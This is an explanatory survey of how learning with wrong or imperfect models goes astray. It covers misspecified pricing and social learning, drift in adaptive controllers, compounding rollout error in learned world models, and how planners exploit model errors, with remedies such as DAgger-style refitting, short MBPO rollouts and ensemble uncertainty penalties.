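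Repeated retraining may not converge to a single action. In one example, a seller can charge 2 and sell 34 units, or charge 10 and sell 2 units, so a price of 2 brings in far more money. True demand is 42 minus 4 times the price, but the seller considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting model has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3. It predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, which would bring in more money, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting model predicts more revenue at a price of 2, so the seller lowers it again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods.

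The loop can also strengthen a false belief. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two results are independent, and the feedback has no effect. The instructor, unaware of regression to the mean, expects the second result to equal the first plus an effect from the feedback.

Suppose the instructor begins by honestly praising the better half of the students and criticising the rest. The praised students do worse the second time and the criticised ones do better, so criticism seems to work, and the instructor starts to criticise some good performances too. The instructor now praises only the very best results, which are followed by even larger drops, so praise looks more harmful than before. If the instructor's penalty for undeserved criticism is twice the amount by which the performance was above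 average, the share of criticised students rises from 50% to 79% and then settles at 81%. As this penalty approaches zero, the instructor ends up criticising everyone.

A wrong model can also lead to optimal decisions. Suppose a taxpayer believes that a progressive tax consists of a fixed amount plus a constant rate. If random shocks to income follow a normal distribution, this taxpayer learns the correct average marginal rate at their own level of effort. Their decision about how much to work depends on that rate, so they work the optimal amount. A taxpayer who leaves out the fixed amount learns the average tax rate instead, which is lower than the marginal rate, and works too much.

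### Fitting a wrong model where it will be used

Model exploitation makes a planner more likely than the taxpayer to run into its model's errors. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when no model in the class is correct. They begin with the common approach of collecting exploration data, fitting a model once and computing the best policy in that model. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and the planner finds the model's best policy, then compared with any rival policy,

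excess cost ≤ ½ × (C_new + C_rival) × γ/(1−γ)² × ε

Here ε is the model's average error on the exploration data, measured in L1 distance. Each C is the coverage ratio from the theory of value error, which is large if a policy often meets states and actions that are rare in the data. C_rival is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee matching a policy that spends its time in unexplored states. C_new is the main difficulty, because the data must cover a policy that doesn't exist yet.

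More data of the same kind can't solve this, because it doesn't remove misspecification. Exploring all states and actions evenly bounds C_new, but the bound grows with the number of states and actions.

Ross and Bagnell's solution is a version of DAgger that trains a dynamics model instead of an imitator. In each round, half of the new data come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy on the real system. The algorithm then refits the model to all the data so far and plans a new policy. For the best policy in the series,

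excess cost ≤ C_rival × γ/(1−γ)² × (ε_best + regret)

where ε_best is the average error of the best single model in hindsight on the pooled data, and the regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. C_new has disappeared. To compare two policies, a model must be accurate on the states that each of them visits. Half of the data now come directly from the planner's own policy, and the other half cover the rival's states as well as C_rival allows.

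The difference can be large. With γ = 0.99, the total cost is at most 100. If C_rival is 2, C_new is 100 and the model error is 0.0001 in both cases, the bound on the excess cost, ignoring regret, is about 50 for the single fit and about 2 for the iterative method.

The guarantee is weak if every model in the class fits the pooled data badly, but engineers can then see the large error and know that they need a better class of models. With a single fit, they don't get this warning, because the model's error on the exploration data can be tiny even when the policy fails. There is also no general guarantee for the last policy in the series, though it often does as well as the best one.

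Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, using linear models. One task was to hover, with or without a control delay that the models could not represent. They tried three kinds of exploration data: random variations around the desired flight path, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with added noise. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three, but the single fit did so with only one in each version of the task. The iterative method also eventually beat the expert. The second task was a harder manoeuvre, circling a point with the helicopter's nose towards the centre, and the iterative method did better than the single fit with every kind of data.

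The exploration half turned out to be important. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data only in the first round, so after 50 equal rounds the expert data made up 2% of the total. The method improved at first, then plateaued. When exploration data are so scarce, the model can fit them poorly and still fit the current policy's data well, so the planner may never identify a better policy.

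### Controllers that adjust themselves

An adaptive controller retrains continuously, adjusting its settings during operation based on the gap between the system's output and that of a reference model, which describes the desired response. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of state variables in the system and the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the action and the output.

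Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how these controllers could fail when that assumption was slightly wrong, as it is for every physical system. In their main example, the designer assumes that the output follows the action with a lag of about one second. The simulated system also has a well-damped response about 15 times faster, which the designer has left out. The controller computes

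action = k_r × target + k_y × measured output

and adjusts both settings as it runs. In the assumed system, the loop is stable for every negative k_y. In the simulated one, it becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

The data may contain no sign of this limit. If the target is constant and the output has reached it, the action depends only on the sum of the two settings, which must be 0.5 in this example. Settings of 1.5 and −1 have this sum, but so do 20.5 and −20, which make the real loop unstable.

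A small disturbance can push the settings along this line. The controller changes k_y in proportion to minus the error times the measured output. A wobble in the measured output appears in both factors, so their product contains the wobble's square. The square is never negative, so on average it keeps pushing k_y down. In a simulation with a target of 2 and a wobble of 0.5, the output seemed to settle, but k_y drifted for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable.

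Making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure. The time to instability scales with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes that time four times as long. A fixed linear controller doesn't have this problem, because disturbances can't change whether its loop is stable.

Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster way for the loop to become unstable. At 16.1 radians per second, the system's response is exactly out of step with the controller's action, so attempts to correct an oscillation strengthen it. A target that oscillated at this frequency destabilised the loop within 20 seconds, whereas a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not. Designers can avoid such targets, but they cannot control the disturbances.

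### Repairs, and the case for varied input

One standard repair, called σ-modification, constantly pulls the parameter estimates back towards zero, which limits how far a persistent disturbance can move them. In the simulations in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller without this pull kept its output close to the target under such a disturbance, but its parameter estimates grew without limit, a problem that could not be seen from the output alone.

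The pull also acts when there is no disturbance. According to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), this makes the parameter estimates unreliable. The system is then only guaranteed to come within some distance of its target, and that distance depends on the unknown parameter. The paper favours combining a dead zone, which stops the adjustment while the error is small, with additional damping and updates that slow down as the controller's reactions become stronger.

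Another repair, projection, keeps the settings within limits fixed in advance. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that projection keeps a system with one state variable bounded for any target signal and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the 1985 example. In that example, a designer could forbid values of k_y below −10, but would need some idea of where instability begins to choose that limit.

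The controllers may have failed because their input varied too little for them to learn from. Åström (1984) attributed such failures to this cause in *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control*, and repeated the argument in a commentary printed with the article by Rohrs and colleagues. A constant target determines only one setting, so a controller that adjusts two can end up anywhere on a line of possible pairs. A sinusoidal target determines both, and the drift stops if the sinusoid is slow enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics and large enough to outweigh the disturbances.

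This explains the drift well, but it doesn't make robustness easy to achieve. Rohrs and colleagues agree that variation helps, but warn that a controller may even then tolerate only extremely small model errors. The oscillating targets that destabilised their controllers were already varied enough by the usual measure, so the frequency and strength of the variation also matter. Many users also want a constant output, not one that the controller keeps disturbing in order to learn.

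A compromise is to adapt only when the data are informative. Åström summarises this in his commentary as "don't fit a model to bad data". In *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms*, Hägglund and Åström (2000) describe industrial controllers that do this. They also propose suspending adaptation in other misleading situations, such as just after a sudden change in load or when a signal has reached its limit.

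### When people learn from each other's choices

The adaptive controller drifts because every setting along a line fits its data equally well. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, find a similar weakness in a large population where everyone wants to know some fact, such as the quality of a new product. Each person receives one private clue at the start, then in every period meets someone at random and sees what they choose. Choices depend on both beliefs about quality and personal taste. If people know how tastes vary in the population, nearly everyone eventually learns the truth.

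One of their examples is fake recommendations. Suppose 2% of people always recommend a product, whatever its quality, but everyone believes that only 1% do. Half of the genuine customers would recommend the product if they knew its true quality. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume everyone sees the overall share of recommendations in each round.

If beliefs are correct at first, the 2% of customers who are fake and half of the remaining 98% recommend the product, for a total of 51%. Someone who expects only 1% to be fake concludes that 50.5% of genuine customers must like it, so its quality must be slightly higher than they thought. In the next round, slightly more genuine customers recommend it, which raises the estimate again. Each round multiplies the share of genuine customers who do not recommend it by 0.98/0.99. After 100 rounds, 82% of genuine customers recommend the product, and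 after 300 rounds 98% do. This continues until everyone is certain that the product has the highest quality they consider possible. People eventually reach the same belief about a worse product, but it takes longer.

Frick and colleagues prove a more general result for people who see one choice at a time and apply Bayes' rule. For any true distribution of tastes and any level of quality, there is an arbitrarily small misperception of tastes that makes almost everyone certain of that level, whatever the true quality is. This is possible because a shared belief can last only if the share of people who act on it matches the share everyone expects, and that condition doesn't involve the true quality.

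The seller with the wrong slope sees real customers respond to the price in every period, so true demand keeps correcting the seller's estimate. Errors in belief build up as they do in a rollout. Each round multiplies the existing error by k, which takes the place of L, and adds a new error δ, so the total settles at δ/(1−k) if k is between −1 and 1. For the seller, k is −1/18. In the population, private clues lose their influence over time, and people then learn only from choices based on beliefs. If everyone understood tastes correctly, any shared belief would reproduce itself, so k would be 1. A small, constant misreading of tastes then adds up round after round.

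New private evidence in every period would bring k below 1, so the long-run error would again shrink to zero as the misperception does. But if the evidence is so weak that each round removes only 0.1% of the existing error, the total still grows to 1,000 times δ. Frick and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their full model, where a tiny misperception can still make long-run beliefs almost independent of the truth if the evidence is weak enough.

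Having only a few possible answers also helps. If a product can only be good or bad, an excess of half a percentage point in recommendations will not make people mistake one for the other. For any finite list of quality levels, sufficiently small misperceptions are harmless, but the tolerance shrinks towards zero as the list grows. A few people who understand tastes correctly can also keep everyone else close to the truth if they know exactly how many others are mistaken. If they misjudge that number even slightly, this is no longer guaranteed.

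The result applies to the very long run, and smaller errors take longer to distort beliefs. If people believed that 1.9% of recommendations were fake instead of 1%, the same shift in beliefs would take about ten times as many rounds. Most misperceptions are less harmful than the worst ones. Under mild conditions, beliefs still vary with the true quality, but only in a few large steps.

A single learner can also stop receiving the evidence that would correct its mistakes, for example if it pays for information only while in doubt and then becomes certain. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023) shows that in settings like this, a vanishingly small error in the model can make learning fail in an extreme way, even if a learner with the correct model would have found the truth.

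## Experiments on multi-step prediction

To measure how errors grow along a rollout, an experimenter gives a trained model a real starting state and a fixed list of actions, then compares its predictions with what happened. The actions come from recordings or a random generator, so no planner has searched for ones that exploit the model's errors. The test shows how large the error is after the first few steps and how fast it grows from there. A remedy that lowers only the early error helps by about the same percentage at every horizon, whereas one that slows the growth helps more the further ahead the model predicts.

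### The system or the model?

Lambert and colleagues varied one factor at a time to find out what makes prediction errors grow. Their main test system has three state variables and linear dynamics whose eigenvalues all equal a chosen number ρ. Random actions and a little noise disturb it at every step. They trained neural networks on 100 runs, tested them on another 100, and measured the squared forecast error at each step after scaling every variable to the range from 0 to 1.

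The choice of ρ mattered most. The error levelled off when ρ was well below 1, and systems with ρ below 0.25 all gave similar results. It became much larger as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. The reason can be seen in a system with one state variable, where each state is ρ times the previous one plus random noise with a variance of 1. A model with the exact value of ρ still can't predict the noise, and its expected squared error levels off at 1/(1−ρ²), which is 1.07 for ρ = 0.25, 5.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 50 for ρ = 0.99. For ρ = 1.01, the error never levels off and reaches about a million after 500 steps.

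More noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Adding state variables had the same effect once Lambert and colleagues limited how far the system could stretch a disturbance before it faded. Without this limit, going from 3 to 81 variables seemed to speed up the growth, even with ρ fixed at 0.5. The larger systems had more connections between variables, so they could stretch a disturbance much further. The size of the network and the amount of training data had little effect. On three simulated robot tasks, the type of model mattered, but no type was best on all of them.

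They conclude that the underlying system usually affects forecast error much more than the choice of model does. The design of the main experiment partly guarantees this result. The effect of the actions changed at random from run to run, so no model could learn it, and it caused most of the error. Removing it cut the error about 100-fold.

Other experiments show that a model can be unstable even when the system it predicts is stable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares networks with and without layer normalisation, a component that rescales a network's internal signals. The rollout error exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without layer normalisation and in none with it. Where the error exploded, it did so sooner if the training data covered a narrower range of behaviour. With layer normalisation, the predicted states stayed in a normal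 range. The simulated robots and the actions were the same for both kinds of network, so the networks caused the explosion.

An error can level off and still be large. Lambert and colleagues note that in most of their simulated tasks, forecasts were already useless for control by then. Once a forecast has lost all information about the starting state, its error can't grow much further if the real states stay within a limited range. Venkatraman (2017) describes a similar effect in modelling a video of a fireplace, where a model that is too stable produces a picture that settles towards the average frame and stops changing.

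### Errors that spread through a network

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of systems whose state is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. A node might be a software tool or a task, and an edge might mean that one task depends on another. The model predicts each node's next state from the current states of that node and its neighbours, so an error at one node can spread to others.

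Song and Cai derive a bound on error growth in which the growth factor per step is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix multiplied by a measure of how strongly the model can amplify its inputs. They tested it on simulated 50-node graphs of seven shapes. The eigenvalue ranges from 2 for a chain to 49 for a complete graph, in which every node is joined to every other. The estimated growth factors in the trained models were 8.7 for the chain and 225 for the complete graph.

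The measured errors hardly grew, although even a factor of 8.7 would allow an error to grow 10³⁰-fold over 32 steps. After 32 steps, the median squared error was 0.0005 on the chain and 0.00017 on the complete graph, the lowest of the seven graphs. One likely reason is that the simplest model in the paper scales its inputs by the number of neighbours, which makes the largest eigenvalue 1 for every graph. A node with 49 neighbours then receives something close to an average, in which independent errors partly cancel.

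Song and Cai compared six types of model over 1 to 48 steps. They conclude that rollout error increases with the horizon, though their figures show only a modest increase for most models. One of the six, a basic graph network, was already inaccurate after one step, with a squared error of 0.58, and its error was 0.99 from step 16 onwards. The errors of the other five fell over the first eight steps and then rose by between 10% and 62% by step 48. The smallest rise was in a model that did not use the graph. These errors are medians, which hide some failures. Rollouts diverged in all three repetitions of the experiment on graphs with a few highly connected hubs, but in none on the complete graph.

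Song and Cai also injected errors into the nodes of graphs with fixed edges, and the errors soon faded. This suggests that the combination of system and model was stable, so the experiment can't show how much a graph's shape matters when the combination is unstable. They did find a weak tendency for errors to grow faster where the estimated factor was larger.

When edges change over time, the model must predict them too, and a wrong edge passes later information to the wrong node. After 32 steps, models trained on changing graphs had one-eleventh the error of models trained on fixed ones, and their error was lower in all 36 comparisons. The 32-step figure covers only one horizon, so it doesn't show whether training on changing graphs lowered the starting error or slowed its growth. Song and Cai also report that, in all 108 models, the growth factor in their error bound was higher when node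 and edge errors were coupled. But this follows from their formula whenever each kind of error affects the other, so it isn't separate evidence that the actual errors grew faster.

The proposed remedy penalises large network weights and rollout errors during training, and gives extra weight to important nodes. It had the lowest error over one and two steps, but an ordinary message-passing network did slightly better from four steps onwards.

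### Training a model on its own outputs

A model that starts from recorded states may soon predict a state that can't exist. Venkatraman gives the example of a pendulum, whose position always lies on a circle. A slightly wrong prediction puts it just inside or outside the circle. Nobody can record what happens next from there, because the real pendulum can't leave the circle.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how small prediction errors can grow in a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the 7 × 7 block of pixels around it on the previous screen. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single screen doesn't reveal which way it is moving, so the model may predict its next position wrongly. That error can produce a screen that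 never occurs in the game. The model wasn't trained on such screens, so it makes more errors around the first one, and after a few steps whole targets disappear.

The model in this example has the lowest one-step error that its design allows. Another model of the same design makes the same mistakes on real screens but still makes sensible predictions from a corrupted one. Both models have the same one-step error because it is measured only on real screens.

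Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the game side by side with the same actions. At each step, the model receives its own previous prediction as input and learns to predict the real next screen. This teaches it to recover from its own mistakes.

*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) uses a similar idea that needs no further access to the real system. Its method, Data as Demonstrator, first fits a one-step model to recordings and rolls it out from the start of each one. It then pairs every predicted state with the recorded state from the next time step, adds these pairs to the training data and fits the model again. Suppose a recording contains the values 10, 9 and 8.1, and the model predicts 9.5 for the second value. The method adds a training example in which 9.5 leads to 8.1. After several rounds, it keeps the model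 with the lowest error on held-out recordings. Minimising the error of the whole rollout directly is a harder optimisation problem, even for linear models, because the same parameters are applied repeatedly.

Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, tested the method with linear models on a simulated cart with a pole and on two recordings of a toy car on a slot track. The typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

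| | Ordinary, 50 steps | Ordinary, 300 steps | With the method, 50 steps | With the method, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 33.5 | 222.9 | 24.3 | 165.4 |
| Slot car, first recording | 0.0125 | 0.541 | 0.0120 | 0.029 |
| Slot car, second recording | 0.0073 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 | 0.0079 |

The method greatly slowed error growth in only one of the three cases. In the first slot-car recording, the ordinary model's largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, which amplifies an error about 38-fold over 300 steps. The method reduced the eigenvalue to 0.9986, just inside the stable range. For the cart and pole, the method's error was about a quarter lower at both horizons, so the error grew almost equally fast with either model. In the second slot-car recording, both models' errors were small and grew little, and the ordinary model was more accurate at some horizons.

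Training a model on its own outputs can also make the model worse. If a target has vanished from a predicted screen, and the training example pairs that screen with a real one that shows the target, the model may learn that targets can appear from nowhere. It then predicts stranger screens in the next round, which make still worse training examples. When Talvitie trained a single model on rollouts of up to 15 steps, the results improved at first but deteriorated as the training rollouts became longer, even though the model could in principle have learned this version of the game perfectly. Shorter training rollouts gave better results. Using a separate model for each step also prevented the problem, because no model affected its own inputs.

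Talvitie measured success by the score of a simple planner rather than by forecast error. When the bullseyes moved, the model was useful only if it was trained with self-correction. Ordinary training did better than self-correction when the bullseyes were fixed, a case the model could represent exactly.

The method also assumes that the real system isn't random. If a game tosses a coin once and leaves it lying, the real coin and a perfect model's simulated coin will show different sides in half of the paired runs. In those runs, training penalises the perfect model for predicting that its simulated coin will keep showing the same side.

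### Predicting further ahead in one step

Another remedy is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. The multi-step model of Asadi and colleagues does this by using a separate function for each number of steps ahead. During a rollout, a policy may still use the intermediate predictions to choose its next action.

Asadi and colleagues tested the forecasts on a simulated lunar lander, up to eight steps ahead. Before adding each new landing to the training data, they predicted from every state observed in it, using the actions the policy had taken. The multi-step model was more accurate at the longer horizons, so it slowed the growth of errors, at least over eight steps. Training eight functions takes eight times as much computation as training one, although the total running time in their experiments less than doubled.

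The eight functions can also be combined. A forecast eight steps ahead can use the eight-step function once, the one-step function eight times, or any mixture, such as the three-step function and then the five-step function. There are 128 combinations. In a preliminary test on a two-link pendulum, averaging the forecasts of several randomly chosen combinations gave a lower error than using the one-step or eight-step function alone.

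Direct prediction can also be difficult, because a distant state can depend on the present one in a complicated way. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that the method "relocates" the difficulty of long forecasts rather than removing it. For example, suppose a system doubles a number at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. A graph of the next value against the current one is a sawtooth with two teeth, but the graph for ten steps ahead has 1,024, and a direct model must learn them all. A rollout needs only the one-step rule, but an error in its first step can grow up to 512-fold over the remaining nine. Which method does better depends on whether the direct model's error rises more slowly with the horizon than the rollout's. The earlier linear analysis by Somalwar and colleagues found that it often doesn't when the model receives the full state.

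One compromise is to take fewer, larger steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains two models on recordings of robot arms. Both predict a list of numbers that summarises the camera image. The fine model predicts one short step at a time. The coarse model predicts from one point to another that can be seconds later, and a separate network compresses all the arm's commands in between into four numbers.

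The paper compares the two models' forecasts over two seconds of recordings from DROID, a collection of robot-arm data. The fine model needs up to 16 steps to cover this period, while the coarse model needs only one. The fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate from 1.5 seconds onwards. The coarse model's error started larger, probably partly because of the compressed commands, but grew more slowly. The test doesn't show what happens when the coarse model takes several steps in a row and its errors can also accumulate.

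Lambert and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor. A model trained on less frequent measurements predicted the same period more accurately because it needed fewer steps to cover it.

### Predicting all steps in parallel

*Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts ten future states at once, with one slot for each step. Each slot receives the current state and all the actions up to its step, and can use the internal signals of earlier slots. The network turns the slots into predicted states only at the end. A finished prediction therefore can't affect later ones in the same block of ten, although an error in the internal signals still can.

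Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: moving a cube, pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms and reaching with an arm. All the models used the same fixed summary of the camera image, so their squared errors are comparable. The paper reports average errors over the first 5, 10 and 15 steps, from which we can calculate the average for steps 11 to 15. The table below compares their model with one that predicts a single step at a time.

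| Task | One at a time, steps 1–5 | One at a time, steps 11–15 | Growth | Parallel, steps 1–5 | Parallel, steps 11–15 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.017 | 0.068 | 3.9× | 0.013 | 0.037 | 2.8× |
| T-shaped block | 0.031 | 0.362 | 11.6× | 0.019 | 0.188 | 10.0× |
| Two rooms | 0.114 | 0.439 | 3.9× | 0.040 | 0.192 | 4.9× |
| Reaching | 0.013 | 0.040 | 3.0× | 0.0007 | 0.0015 | about 2× |

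The parallel model had lower error everywhere, but much of the advantage was already there in the first five steps. After that, its error grew clearly more slowly than the other model's when moving the cube, only slightly more slowly when pushing the block, and faster in the two-room task. In a further test with a different image summary, the parallel model's error grew more slowly. It was 19% lower than the other model's over 5 steps and 36% lower over 20.

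Removing the feedback of predictions wasn't enough. To predict more than ten steps, the model has to start a new block from its own predictions, so Feng and colleagues also trained it on such starting points. Without this training, its average error on the block-pushing task was 5% higher over 10 steps and 25% higher over 30. Over 30 steps, the model without this training also had a higher error than a simpler parallel model whose slots don't exchange signals. In this experiment, training on the model's own outputs slowed the growth of errors, much as it did for the unstable slot-car model.

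### What forecast error leaves out

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states, "Prediction accuracy and decision utility are separate properties." Lambert and colleagues tested a model that always predicts zero for every state variable. Its long-range forecast error was competitive with those of the neural networks in some tests, but a controller could not use it to choose actions because it predicts the same future for every action.

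Much less extreme models can have the same fault. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + 0.1u plus noise, where the noise and the recorded actions u each have a variance of 1. A model that leaves out the action has a mean squared one-step error of 1.01, compared with 1 for the perfect model. The two score almost the same on a forecasting test, but a controller can use only the perfect model to choose the direction of its action.

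Training a model to correct its own prediction errors can hide a related problem. When a prediction strays from a recorded path, the model is trained to predict that the next state is back on that path. This helps if only the forecast was wrong. But a real car that is 20 centimetres too far to the left stays there unless someone steers, and a model trained this way may predict that the car will return on its own. The model's rollouts could become more accurate while its predictions about real deviations become worse, and a controller needs those predictions to decide when to correct.

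Coverage matters for testing as well as for training, because a low average error does not measure accuracy on states and actions missing from the test data. Testing whether lower forecast error leads to better decisions requires experiments in which a planner or a policy uses the models.

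## Experiments on planning and policy training with a learned model

A forecasting test uses actions fixed in advance, so it can't show how much harm model exploitation does when a planner or training algorithm chooses the actions.

### How a search collects errors

Suppose a planner has to choose among 10 equally good plans. The model's estimate of each plan's value contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so the estimate for any single plan is right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and because the plans are equally good, this is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 10 such errors is 1.5σ on average. With 100 plans it is 2.5σ, and with 1,000 plans 3.2σ. Searching more plans therefore raises the estimated value of the chosen plan without improving its actual value.

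If the plans differ in quality, searching helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors have the same standard deviation, σ. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to be 3.5σ better than average, but only half of that advantage is real. If the errors are three times as large as the differences in quality, only a tenth of the apparent advantage is real.

The problem is worse when the model is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 equally good plans stay on familiar roads, where the error has a standard deviation of 1, and the other 100 use unfamiliar roads, where it is 5. The largest error is about 3 among the familiar plans and about 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner almost always picks an unfamiliar road. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, likewise notes that optimisers tend towards a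 model's errors in regions the training data do not cover.

Training a policy inside a model is also a search, though a slower one, so it can collect errors in the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares model exploitation with the Lucas critique, the 1976 argument that a government policy derived from an estimated model of the economy can fail once people adapt to the policy.

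### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) tried to get the benefits of a learned model without letting the policy exploit its errors. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), uses the model for only a few steps at a time. They based it on a bound on how far a policy's real return (its discounted total reward) can fall below the return the model predicts.

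Let ε_m be the model's average one-step error, in total variation distance, on the states that the data-collecting policy visits. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between that policy's choice of actions and the new policy's. If rewards are at most 1 per step, then

real return ≥ predicted return − 2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 4ε_π/(1−γ)

A new policy is certain to be an improvement if its predicted gain exceeds the two subtracted terms. As in the simulation lemma, the horizon 1/(1−γ) appears squared. With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.1%, the terms total almost 60, out of a maximum return of 100, so hardly any predicted gain would be large enough.

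Janner and colleagues therefore considered rollouts that branch off from real experience. Each one starts in a recorded state and follows the new policy inside the model for k steps. The recorded states are real but out of date, because an older policy reached them. A longer rollout gives the new policy more influence over the simulated experience but also adds model error. In their second bound, lengthening the rollout from k to k+1 steps removes γ^k × ε_π and adds ε_m + 2ε_π (both multiplied by the same constant). The added amount is always larger, so according to this bound the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

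The problem comes from the term 2ε_π, which rests on the assumption that the model gets much worse as the policy moves away from the data. To measure how much worse it actually gets, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and tested them, without retraining, on policies from later in the optimisation. The error rose as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly for models with more training data.

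Let ε′ be the model's error under the new policy. An extra step now removes γ^k × ε_π and adds only ε′, so a longer rollout helps while γ^k × ε_π is larger than ε′. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε′ is 90% of ε_π, and 69 steps if ε′ is 50% of ε_π. If ε′ exceeds ε_π, the best length is still zero. This version justifies using the model for a limited number of steps, although Janner and colleagues chose the lengths for their experiments by trial.

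The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit several neural network models to all the real data so far.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and add the results to the data.
3. Draw many states at random from the real data and, from each one, roll out the current policy for k steps in the model.
4. Improve the policy on this simulated experience, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

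MBPO uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method, for the last step. SAC also learns to estimate the long-run value of each action, including rewards that come after a rollout ends. A one-step rollout can therefore train a policy for a 1,000-step task.

On simulated robots, MBPO learned much faster than SAC alone. With a four-legged robot called Ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Part of the difference might have come from MBPO's many updates per step, so Janner and colleagues also ran SAC with as many updates but no model, and it learned only slightly faster than before.

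One experiment varied rollout length on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The best schedule began with one step and gradually rose to 15, but a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but worked less well than short ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

To check whether a trained Hopper policy exploited the model, Janner and colleagues compared its return in the model with its return in the real environment. A policy that exploited the model would have a much higher return in the model. The two returns were highly correlated, and the model tended to underestimate the real return on Hopper and the other tasks. They infer that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which searches for actions inside a model at every step, also found little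 difference between predicted and actual returns on its test task, swinging up a two-link pendulum.

Short rollouts may not fully explain MBPO's results, however. MBPO keeps collecting data with its current policy, so an action that the model overrates soon appears in the training data, along with its real outcome. The Hopper comparison can't separate this effect from that of rollout length.

The success also did not carry over to similar tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO with unchanged settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. On six of them, the policy failed to improve during training. MBPO without its simulated data is SAC, so the simulated data must have caused the failures. A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), points out that these experiments used one-step rollouts, so the failures cannot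 have come from errors that accumulate over a rollout. A model's single-step predictions can evidently be enough to keep a policy from improving.

A fixed rollout length is also a compromise if the model is more accurate in some states than in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the length vary with the state. Their method learns to estimate how much prediction error will accumulate from each state, in the same way that other methods learn to estimate accumulated reward. It then averages value estimates from rollouts of several lengths, giving less weight to lengths with a large expected error.

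Xiao and colleagues tested a method that adapts rollout length in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. Learning diverged with fixed-length rollouts. The adaptive method used long rollouts in the three good rooms and short ones in the bad room, and it beat both the fixed-length method and a model-free method. The model's error was easy to locate in this test because the researchers had added it by hand.

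### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another defence is to steer the search away from actions whose effects the model may predict poorly. To identify these actions, engineers train an ensemble, a group of models that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data they learn from. The models make similar predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are scarce, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines disagreement as the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean of all the predictions.

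At every step of a rollout, MBPO picks one model from its ensemble at random, so a policy gains little from an action that only one model overrates. MBPO does not compute how much the models disagree.

Penalties are more common in offline learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, without new trials in the environment. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from every predicted reward. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes MOReL, another method from the same year, which ends a simulated run when the models disagree too much.

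Suppose five models all give a value of 5 to driving through a bend at normal speed. For driving through it fast, their estimates are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The mean is 9, so a planner without a penalty chooses to go fast. The average squared distance from the mean is 2. If the penalty is three times that, the fast option scores 9 − 6 = 3, which is less than 5, so the planner chooses normal speed.

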